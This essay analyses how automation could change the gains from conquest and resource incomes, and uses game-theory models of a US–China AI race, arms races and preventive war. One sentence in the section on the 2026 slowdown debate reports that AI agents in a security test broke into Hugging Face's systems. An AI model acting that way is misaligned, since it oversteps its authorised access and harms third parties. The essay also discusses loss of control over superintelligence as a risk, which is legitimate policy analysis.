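*The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks, 1999) argued that the gains from conquest had since fallen significantly in the most advanced economies. Multinational companies now divide production among many countries, so an army that captures one country gets only some of the steps. Firms elsewhere can withhold the rest, as they probably would if China seized Taiwan's chip plants. In the introduction to *Producing Security* (2007), Brooks concluded that dispersed production promotes peace among the great powers but, on balance, worsens relations among developing countries. This fits the idea that mines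 and oilfields are easier to capture than a share in a global supply chain.

### Occupation without workers

Everyone in this debate assumed that a conqueror needed other people. Angell argued that an invader needed merchants who would go on trading, and Liberman that it needed workers and officials who would obey. An occupier whose machines could mine, build and drive would depend much less on any of them. The Ruhr miners could hold out for eight months because France needed someone to dig up the coal, and their strike would have achieved nothing if the mines had been automated.

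An occupier that did not need the inhabitants would also have less reason to keep them alive. In Eastern Europe during the Second World War, Germany wanted farmland for its own settlers, and its planners intended to starve, deport or enslave tens of millions of people. Labour shortages later led German officials to keep some of their intended victims alive as forced workers. A government with plenty of machine labour would not face that shortage. Similarly, in Tilly's account of Europe, ordinary people won rights partly because rulers needed their taxes and service.

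Even if an occupier did not need the local population, those people could still blow up its pipelines and power lines, and it would have to guard its machines. Brooks's argument would also apply strongly to automated industry, because robots and data centres that depend on foreign software and spare parts would be of little use to a conqueror, as Taiwan's chip plants would be. A government that wants a rival's AI model can try to copy the files without occupying any territory.

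Automation might make advanced cities less tempting to a conqueror and thinly populated land with good resources more tempting, because the systems an automated city relies on could be switched off from abroad, while a copper deposit or a sunny desert can't be. How much more tempting that land becomes depends on how valuable its resources become.

### An example of how resource incomes could change

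To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose an economy produces everything from a fixed quantity of natural resources, R, and a quantity of machine labour, M. Resource owners start with 5 per cent of all income and machine owners with 95 per cent. M then grows tenfold.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If resources become 1 per cent more expensive relative to machine labour, producers use σ per cent more machine labour per unit of resources. If σ is constant, as economists often assume, the ratio of resource income to machine income is proportional to (M/R)^((1−σ)/σ), where M and R are the quantities of machine labour and resources.

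If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the ratio rises tenfold, from 5:95 to 50:95. Resource owners then receive 50/145 of all income, or about 34 per cent. If σ is 2, the exponent is −0.5, so the ratio falls by a factor of about 3.2, to 1.58:95, and their share drops to about 1.6 per cent.

| Elasticity of substitution | Total output | Resource owners' share of income | Price of resources in terms of output |
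|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 times as large | 34% | 48 times as high |
| 1 | 8.9 times as large | 5% | 8.9 times as high |
| 2 | 9.3 times as large | 1.6% | 3.1 times as high |

Resources become more valuable in all three cases, even when their share of income falls, because ten times as much machine labour now works with each tonne. With an elasticity of 0.5, resources eventually limit the whole economy to at most 20 times its original output, however many machines the country builds.

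Whether the price or the share matters more for war depends on what a war would destroy, because losses in Fearon's model are measured relative to the value of the prize. Suppose two states dispute some resources, each would lose 0.1 of the resources' value in a war, and those losses grow in line with the economy. If the resource share rises from 5 to 34 per cent, each side's loss falls to about 0.015 of the prize, and the bargaining range narrows from 0.2 to about 0.03. If the share instead falls to 1.6 per cent, each side's loss rises to about 0.3 and the range triples. But if an attacker can take a lightly defended deposit at a fixed cost, the higher price could tempt it whether the share rises or falls.

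### What would decide which case holds

The future value of land and raw materials depends most on whether cheap machine labour can find more of whatever runs short, use less of it or replace it. If machines also made ten times as much of each resource usable, resource owners would keep their original 5 per cent share of income, however easily other inputs could substitute for resources.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect an "industrial explosion" in which robots build factories that make more robots, until production doubles every few years or even every few months. Human labour would no longer limit growth, which could accelerate until natural resources became scarce. They think that point is a long way off. Humanity uses energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so collecting the light that falls on less than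 2 per cent of the oceans would raise the supply a hundredfold.

By their own figures, solar plants on that scale would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, roughly three times the known and estimated deposits. The Earth's crust contains thousands of times more than the plants would need, but most of it is too thinly spread to be worth mining today. If machines could extract it cheaply, labour would in effect substitute for rich ore, and the elasticity would be high. If they could not, the owners of the good deposits would become very rich.

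Past prices give the optimists some support. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over the next ten years. Simon won, although Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that some resource prices have risen over the long run and others have fallen, with no general upward trend. But metals are easier to replace than land in a particular city, because miners can look for new deposits and manufacturers can switch materials. The economists Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger studied 14 rich countries and attributed about 80 per cent of the rise in house prices after the Second World War to rising land prices.

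A resource that is nearly irreplaceable at first can become fairly easy to economise on over a few decades. John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson found that American producers could hardly replace fossil energy with machines or workers within a single year. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, however, engineers developed energy-saving technology much faster than before.

Fast growth is a particular worry because a new mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. If machine labour multiplied tenfold in five years, resource owners could receive much more of the world's income for a while, even if substitutes eventually brought their share back down. Acemoglu and colleagues expect scarcity to make seizing a resource more attractive when demand is inelastic, as it would be during that period. AI might shorten the delay by speeding up exploration and materials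 research, but it could do less about slow permits and local opposition.

### Why sharing might be cheaper than fighting

Some writers think that growth on this scale would make the division of resources matter much less. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), the engineer Eric Drexler considers two parties dividing a stock of resources. If the stock is fixed, one can gain only if the other loses. If it grows by 50 per cent, both can gain, but each still has a strong reason to take most of it. If it grows by a factor of 1,000, half of the new total is already so much that a larger share adds little by comparison.

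Drexler assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner, so the value of wealth rises with its logarithm. Suppose two states start with equal shares, and one considers trying to take 90 per cent of the new total instead of sharing equally. If it fails, the growth does not happen and it keeps what it has now. With 50 per cent growth, equal sharing would give it 1.5 times its present wealth, and a successful grab would give it 2.7 times. The grab is worth trying if its chance of success exceeds ln 1.5 / ln 2.7, or about 41 per cent. With thousandfold growth, the two outcomes are 1,000 and 1,800 times its present wealth, and the chance would have to exceed about 92 per cent. If failure meant nuclear war, the required chance would be even higher.

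MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument and add that richer people spend more on safety because they have more to lose. They also think that China and the United States might both prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources in such a future to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. But the two governments would have to agree before either knew which of them would win. A country that already had superintelligence would have no incentive to share, which is the commitment problem from Fearon's theory.

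The argument also requires leaders to see the whole expansion coming. Drexler stresses that they must face what is in effect a single decision about it, rather than a series of small ones. This seriously limits the argument, because governments mostly plan from one budget or election to the next. A leader who expects 50 per cent growth over the next few years needs only a 41 per cent chance of success for a grab to look worthwhile, even if a thousandfold increase would have followed.

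The evidence from past growth is mixed. The political scientist Erik Gartzke has found that developed countries compete less over resources than poorer ones do, and clash more over policies and governments. The historian Francis Gavin argues that earlier revolutions have already largely overcome the scarcity of resources, information and security that once dominated world politics. If he is right, those revolutions were a small-scale test of whether abundance reduces rivalry. Conquest became rarer, but the rivalry between China and the United States has grown since 1980, even though both countries are far richer.

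### What would stay scarce

The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance* that AI cannot end scarcity. One reason to agree is that some goods, which economists call positional goods, are valuable only because others lack them. However much the economy grows, only one country can be the most powerful in its region. Growth also cannot duplicate disputed places such as Jerusalem and Taiwan.

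Drexler accepts part of this objection. He thinks large differences in wealth would be easier to live with if even the poorest lived very well, but he admits that the desire for power over others would remain a problem.

Security is the more serious difficulty, because a state's defence depends on its strength relative to its rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which growth keeps accelerating and one country is one period ahead of another on the same path. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's after one period and about 150 times as large after two. The follower's people become much richer, yet their government might lose any ability to resist the leader's demands. Drexler replies that a large difference in resources need not threaten the weaker side, because defence can be made reliable, but he leaves the detailed argument for elsewhere. Until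 someone provides it, a government has good reason to care about its share even when everyone's income is rising.

Even with unlimited fuel, energy use would have a limit, because all the energy people use ends up as heat. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion reactors produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, the planet would warm by about 25 degrees. Long before then, countries would have to agree on how much energy each could use. This would be a new source of dispute, though a much more distant one than copper.

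### Who may claim the seabed and space

New supplies could also come from places that no state owns. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a country with an early lead in AI could build huge solar farms on the high seas or in space, establishing a presence that others would find hard to remove. This resembles a fait accompli, except that no owner would be there to fight back.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a coastal state rights over the resources in and under the sea up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, and over the seabed farther out where its continental shelf continues. Beyond those limits, states may sail, fish and build some installations, but they may not claim sovereignty over the water. Under the convention, the deep seabed is "the common heritage of mankind". No state may claim any of it, and companies need a contract from the International Seabed Authority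 to mine it.

Potato-sized lumps of rock on the ocean floor between Hawaii and Mexico contain nickel, cobalt, manganese and copper. The Authority has issued contracts to explore for them, but its members had not agreed on rules for commercial mining by the end of 2025. The United States never joined the convention. A 1980 American law allows the government to license its own companies to mine the seabed, though the law disclaims any sovereignty over it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up these licences, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days through its American subsidiary. The head of the Authority said mining without its approval would violate international law. American officials regard mining as a freedom of the high seas, while most other governments think the ban on unilateral claims binds even countries that have not joined the convention.

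Space law has a similar gap. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have joined, forbids states to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty or by occupying it. The treaty doesn't specify who owns ore once it has been mined. A 2015 US law lets citizens own what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed comparable laws. A 1979 agreement declares the Moon's resources a common heritage too, but none of the leading space powers joined it.

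The American-led Artemis Accords, which more than 50 countries have signed, endorse extraction and provide for "safety zones" around each operation. China and Russia have not signed and plan a lunar base of their own. Few sites near the Moon's south pole have both ice in dark craters and nearly constant sunlight on the ridges above. A safety zone around one of them could keep rivals out without a formal claim to the ground.

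Space could eventually offer far more resources than Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the opportunity to Russia's expansion between the mid-1500s and 1900, when better weapons helped it acquire land that still supports its power today. The first country to build industry in space could come to dominate the others without attacking them or making them poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that clear rules might prevent this, because other governments would be more willing to intervene against an obvious violation while they still could. They expected major new agreements on space by around 2027, probably well before anyone could mine an asteroid at a profit.

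## How an AI race between states works

If the first country to build very advanced AI could claim the best sites in space or dominate everyone else, each country would have a strong reason to build it first. Governments might then hurry and skip precautions, although all of them would be safer if none did. An AI race in this sense differs from ordinary competition over sales or chips because the haste can ruin the winner as well as the losers.

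### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) contains the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

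Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. Teams don't care who wins if e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

When μ is 1, the largest possible difference in capability is worth as much as dropping every precaution. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster for two teams:

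| What each team knows | High hostility (e = 1) | Lower hostility (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

More hostility makes a disaster more likely in every row. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capability. A team that doesn't know where it stands may win without cutting precautions, so it has something to lose by cutting them. Once it learns that it is weak, it can hardly win unless it cuts them. If every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the level of hostility, e. When e is 1, a lead of 0.5 means a 50 per cent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 means 90 per cent, so close races are the most dangerous.

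Adding teams usually increases the danger too. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them, though few of the projects could have competed with the largest companies.

The result about information is compatible with the earlier suggestion that more openness would lower the risk of war, because the two claims concern different dangers. A government that knows its rival's strength is less likely to start a war by mistake, but a developer that knows its rival's strength can see how much safety it must give up to win. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains a similar disagreement. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long, uncertain period before AGI in which governments misjudge each other, so a faster and more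 open race might be steadier. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because competition already leads companies to cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on governments staying open while they race, and competition gives them reasons for secrecy.

The percentages in the model are illustrations, not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all safety work slows a team down, whereas some safety work makes AI more useful to customers. They also assume a disaster would be equally bad for everyone.

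### A game with two countries

A simpler game shows more clearly why beliefs about the rival matter. Suppose two countries can each develop AI carefully or fast. A careful winner has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a fast winner has a 25 per cent chance. A fast country always beats a careful one, and if both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. For each country, winning safely is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth v, which equals 1 − e in the previous model.

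If v is 0.2 and both countries are careful, each has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.2, which averages 0.6. The 5 per cent risk of catastrophe lowers that to 0.57.

| Choices | Payoffs if v = 0.2 | Payoffs if v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.57 each | 0.855 each |
| Both fast | 0.45 each | 0.675 each |
| One fast, one careful | 0.75 for the fast one, 0.15 for the careful one | 0.75 for the fast one, 0.60 for the careful one |

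At v = 0.2, going fast is better whatever the rival does. Against a careful rival, a country gets 0.75 by going fast and 0.57 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it gets 0.45 by going fast and 0.15 by being careful. Both countries therefore go fast and get 0.45 each, although each would have got 0.57 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

At v = 0.8, a country with a careful rival gets 0.855 by being careful and 0.75 by going fast, so mutual care is now stable. Mutual haste is stable too, because a country with a fast rival gets 0.675 by going fast and only 0.60 by being careful. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to be careful if it expects the other to be. The switch between the two games comes at a v of about 0.58, where 0.95 × (1 + v)/2 equals 0.75.

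A country also needs some confidence that its rival will be careful. At v = 0.8, being careful is the better choice if the country thinks there is at least a 42 per cent chance of this, but at v = 0.6 it needs to be about 94 per cent sure. Inspections that would be good enough for two countries that only mildly dislike each other's success could therefore be useless to two that fear it.

Nobody knows the value of v. An American official who expects a Chinese superintelligence to bring permanent dictatorship will put v near 0, while one who expects China to get rich and mostly leave other countries alone will put it much higher. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

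Whether states race also depends on how dangerous they believe haste to be. Even at v = 0.2, mutual care becomes stable if the risk of catastrophe when a fast state wins rises from 25 to 43 per cent. Two governments could agree about what losing would mean and still race because they think the technology is fairly safe.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The worked game assumes that a careful country never beats a fast one. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), relaxes that assumption. Let A be the value of reaching AGI first, B the value of coming second, and x the chance that a careful country beats a fast one. If either country accelerates, both suffer an expected loss c from misuse, accidents or conflict. A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains an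 extra (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than c, the game has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries are careful and one in which both accelerate. With A at 10, B at 4 and x at 0.2, the gain is 1.8, so both countries would accelerate if c were 1 but could both stay careful if c were 3.

Game theorists usually expect cooperation to become easier when players meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other for cheating, but the arrival of AGI may end the game before any punishment. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Suppose that, if AGI arrives this year, accelerating is worth 1 more than restraint after subtracting the risks. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, careful development must bring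 at least 0.11 more in ordinary benefits than haste in each year without AGI to sustain restraint. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must bring at least 1 more. An agreement would thus be easiest to keep while AGI still seemed distant, but governments would then feel the least need for one.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, starts from a more pessimistic game. The economies of the United States and China would grow most if the two cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of striking first strengthens the pressure to compete. Cooperation to stop the spread of AGI becomes possible only when Root adds shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control. Repeated play makes cooperation harder in Root's model, whereas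 it can help in Abraham and colleagues' model. Such results depend heavily on the payoffs the modeller chooses.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is a trust dilemma if superintelligence could defeat any army, as supporters of the race expect. A rival would then have good reason to attack before the system was finished, and the country that built it would be in mortal danger if it lost control. The few people in charge of the system could also overthrow their own government. Winning would therefore be worth less than it seems, which has the same effect in the worked game as raising v. Rational leaders who understood this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

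The conclusion does not quite follow, because a government can accept that all these dangers are real and still consider a rival's victory just as bad. In an example from Katzke and Futerman themselves, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally terrible, it will build. Katzke and Futerman answer that an agreement could greatly reduce the 20 per cent, and that even imperfect inspections could make restraint worthwhile. Their answer is strongest when the two sides fear the technology more than each other.

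In all of these models, the race ends at a definite point. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) divides the competition into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it. A government that cannot tell whether it has lost may keep racing past the point where the models end.

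### What the two governments say they want

American officials openly describe a race. The Trump administration called its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race* and stated in it that the United States was competing for global dominance in AI. The strategy's measures are mostly meant to speed up data centre construction, lighten regulation and promote exports of American technology, which would make sense even if AGI were decades away. Rendall and colleagues add that a government determined to reach superintelligence first would hardly have loosened its controls on chip sales to China.

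China has announced large ambitions too. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 is mainly about use, and aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly questioned whether every province needed to build up AI, computing power and electric cars. He would probably not have complained about too much investment in AI if he thought China's survival depended on reaching superintelligence first.

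In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), which Rendall and colleagues quote, AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues also see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

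Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh acknowledged in an earlier paper, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's declared aim of global leadership. The two positions are compatible, because a country can want to lead an industry without trying to build a superintelligence first.

Some Chinese companies want to build AGI or superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as his company's ultimate aim in September 2025. Public plans are weak evidence about secret ones, and a country that is behind has reason not to alarm the country that is ahead. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, both restrained only by money and physical limits.

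The race between companies that Ferguson describes is easier to document than the one between governments. It could be just as dangerous, since Armstrong and colleagues' model is about teams and applies even if they are all in the same country.

### Spending and the gap between models

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put private investment in AI in 2025 at 285.9 billion dollars in the United States and 12.4 billion in China. These figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out most Chinese state funding and what large companies spend on their own data centres. Bank of America forecast in 2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach up to 700 billion yuan that year (about 98 billion dollars), more than half of it from the government. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly 400 billion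 dollars on capital investment in 2025, though not all of that was for AI.

China's lower spending does not prove that it has chosen not to race. Export controls limit the chips its companies can buy, so some companies might spend more if the controls were lifted.

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models depend on how researchers measure it. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to fourteen months, and every model that set a new record in that period was American. The Stanford report used a ranking in which people compare two anonymous models' answers, and found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. People may not notice the difference between two good answers to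 an everyday question, so this ranking probably misses differences that appear in harder work.

Some Chinese developers doubt that they will soon catch up. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years.

With a lead of only seven months, Americans worry about being overtaken, and Chinese developers still have a gap to close. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrow lead pushes the leader to give up safety, but that leader expects the race to have one decisive finish. If being first is worth little more than being second, a seven-month gap means a few lost sales and doesn't threaten any country's independence.

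### The argument about slowing down in 2026

The China argument became central to American politics in the late summer of 2026. In August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents in an OpenAI security test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call.

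President Trump rejected it. Rendall and colleagues quote him as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. Later that month, as Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on AI, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had written in August that the country needed measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

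Some argue, following the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, that if the United States slows down alone, China will gain ground and the world will be no safer. This argument is reasonable if China is racing and a small lead would be decisive. It is weaker if Chinese companies are mostly following American ones, because an American slowdown would then also give them less to copy.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should race to build a healthy lead over China, then use part of it to slow down and make AI safe. Based on Epoch's average for the lead, a three-month American pause would have left a lead of about four months if Chinese developers had kept the same pace. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would use its lead this way. The Trump administration has sought dominance in AI but shown little interest in whether a superintelligence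 would do what people want. A government that fears losing its lead will also find reasons to keep it.

The China argument also mostly leaves out competition within the United States. A company that pauses alone will probably lose customers to another American company long before it loses them to a Chinese one. If American companies slowed down together, they could remove much of that pressure while staying ahead of China. Trump treats any slowdown as a concession to China, although American companies are rushing partly to beat each other.

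Rendall and colleagues' case for caution relies partly on China's behaviour and partly on a shared interest. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for keeping AI safe. If better methods cut the fast winner's risk in the worked game from 25 to 10 per cent, two fast countries would each get 0.54 instead of 0.45 at v = 0.2, without any agreement. Haste would also become more tempting, since mutual care would be stable only if v were above about 0.89, but both countries would still be better off than before.

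### Do arms races lead to war?

Besides accidents, many writers fear that an AI race would end in war, as they believe earlier arms races did. Since the 1970s, political scientists have tested whether arms races lead to war. Michael Wallace published the most striking result in 1979, based on 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He found that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

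Critics objected that Wallace had split the world wars into many pairs of countries, so a few large wars supplied most of his evidence. In 1983 Paul Diehl grouped related disputes and measured military build-ups differently. Only 3 of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and 10 of the 13 wars in his data began without a mutual build-up.

In the 1990s Susan Sample compared the rival measures of arms build-ups and found that build-ups made escalation more likely before the Second World War. Some disputes that had looked like exceptions led to war within a few years. After 1945 the link largely disappeared, perhaps because nuclear weapons made great powers more careful.

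All three studies started with disputes, so they could not show whether arms races cause them. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, by Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005), started with rival states instead. It counted an arms race when both rivals increased their military spending or their troops by at least 8 per cent a year for three years in a row. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to have disputes and more likely to go to war. Later work by Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl suggested that arms races are dangerous mainly in long-running rivalries.

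None of these studies can fully separate cause from effect, because governments also buy weapons when they expect to fight. The years before 1914 provide evidence both for and against the idea that arms races cause war. The naval race between Britain and Germany had eased by 1912, two years before they went to war. But Russia's military build-up was part of the reason for war. German generals feared that Russia's army would be too strong to beat once it completed an expansion planned for 1917, and this made some of them willing to fight sooner.

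AI does not fit well into Gibler and colleagues' definition of an arms race, because they counted soldiers and military budgets, whereas most spending on AI comes from companies that want to sell it. By their standard, the United States and China were not in an arms race from 2023 to 2025. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in each of those years, and American military spending also grew by less than the required 8 per cent a year. Official Chinese figures leave out some military spending, but even complete figures would include a data centre only if the military paid for it.

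The narrower competition in military AI looks more familiar. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that arms-race dynamics are already visible in this competition, as armies test AI in current wars and Russia, China, Iran and North Korea share what they have learned. A government also cannot easily tell whether a rival's civilian data centre will serve an army, so commercial investment could frighten it much as a new fleet once did. Jervis worried about this kind of ambiguity.

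Statistics on arms races and war offer only indirect evidence about AI. They suggest that military build-ups are most dangerous between long-standing rivals, and Senese and Vasquez's work on the steps to war suggests that a territorial dispute adds to the danger. The United States and China have been rivals for much of the time since 1949, and they disagree about Taiwan. But both have nuclear weapons, and the link between arms races and war has been weakest in the nuclear age.

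## Attacking or sabotaging a rival before it pulls ahead

An arms race gives the side that expects to lose a reason to attack while it still has a chance of winning. Japan's leaders reasoned this way in 1941 as American shipyards outbuilt their own. If AI shifted power between countries even faster than shipbuilding did, governments might feel the same temptation, and data centres might be among their first targets.

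### When no offer can keep the peace

Robert Powell, who stressed commitment problems as a cause of war, worked out how large and sudden a shift in power must be before no deal can avert a preventive war. Suppose two states dispute a province that yields an income of 1 every year. Both value next year's income at δ times this year's, where δ is a little below 1. If they fight, the winner keeps the province for good, but the war does lasting damage that costs each side d every year. The declining state's chance of winning is p1 if it fights this year and only p2 if it waits.

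An income of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, so fighting now is worth (p1 − d)/(1 − δ) to the declining state. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole income of 1. From next year on, the rising state will concede no more than the declining state could then win by fighting, which is worth (p2 − d)/(1 − δ) at that point. Even the whole prize today cannot buy peace if

(p1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(p2 − d)/(1 − δ),

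which simplifies to

p1 − δ·p2 > (1 − δ)(1 + d).

If δ = 0.9, d = 0.1 and p1 = 0.5, war now is worth 4 to the declining state. If p2 is 0.3, waiting is worth at most 2.8 (1 this year plus 1.8 for all later years), so the state attacks. It would attack at any p2 below about 0.43, so a fall of only about seven percentage points in one year is enough to cause a war.

A gradual decline is much less dangerous. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning still falls from 0.5 to 0.3, but by five points a year over four years. The rising state can then keep the peace by conceding 85 per cent of the income in the first year and 80, 75 and 70 per cent in the next three, before cutting its rival's share to 20 per cent. The rising state would still be better off than if it fought, because it avoids the damage of war and gets most of the income later.

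The formula applies only if p2 is at least as large as d. If p2 is smaller, the declining state would rather surrender later than fight, so it can expect nothing after this year. It then attacks if p1 − d is greater than 1 − δ, which in the example means any d below 0.4. If d exceeds p1, as in a war between two countries that can destroy each other's cities, attacking does more harm than the chance of victory is worth, however fast the rival is rising.

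However, the model assumes that a state that waits will, at worst, lose the province. A government that expects its rival to destroy it might choose even a ruinous war, so the decision to attack depends a good deal on what leaders think a stronger rival would do to them.

### The record of preventive attacks

The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that German leaders brought about the First World War because they expected Russia to overtake them. Germany had the best army in Europe in 1914, but Russia had more than twice as many people, its industry was growing quickly, and French loans were paying for railways that would carry its troops west faster. That spring, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, urged the foreign secretary to bring about a war before Russia finished rearming.

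Many historians accept that the generals thought this way. Copeland went further and argued that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also wanted a general war and steered the July crisis so that Russia would mobilise first and take the blame. Copeland saw Bethmann Hollweg's late appeals to Austria for restraint as mostly for show. Some other historians think Bethmann Hollweg gambled on a short war in the Balkans that Russia might stay out of, and others divide the blame among several governments. Fear of Russia only partly explains the timing, since Moltke had already called for war in December 1912 and Germany did not start one then.

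American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In July 1963 President John F. Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about ways to stop China from getting the bomb, but Khrushchev showed no interest. State Department analysts concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, and that air strikes would probably only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. American analysts had expected China to use plutonium, but the bomb contained enriched uranium, so they had misjudged which plants mattered most.

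Governments have been more willing to attack countries that could do little in return. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs, and that the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to begin a serious weapons programme in secret. Defenders of the raid reply that it deprived Iraq of plutonium and delayed an Iraqi bomb by ten years. American-led forces bombed Iraq's known nuclear sites in 1991, but UN inspectors later found many others.

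Iran's nuclear programme has survived several kinds of attack. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed the main enrichment sites. An early American intelligence report estimated that this set the programme back a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. International inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The bombing did not settle the dispute, and the United States and Iran were at war in 2026.

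These cases suggest that leaders talk about preventive attack more often than they attempt it, at least against strong opponents. Strikes can destroy buildings but usually leave the target with its scientists and a stronger reason to continue its program. None of the attacks on Iraq or Iran carried a risk of nuclear retaliation, so they are weak evidence of what a government would risk against the United States or China.

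### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman warn that a race to superintelligence invites an attack, and this follows from what supporters of the race believe. These supporters expect the winner to dominate militarily, and they think rival governments know this, since otherwise there would be nobody to race against. If both beliefs are true, the rivals must be as frightened as the race's supporters are. In Powell's terms, the rivals expect p2 to fall to nearly zero.

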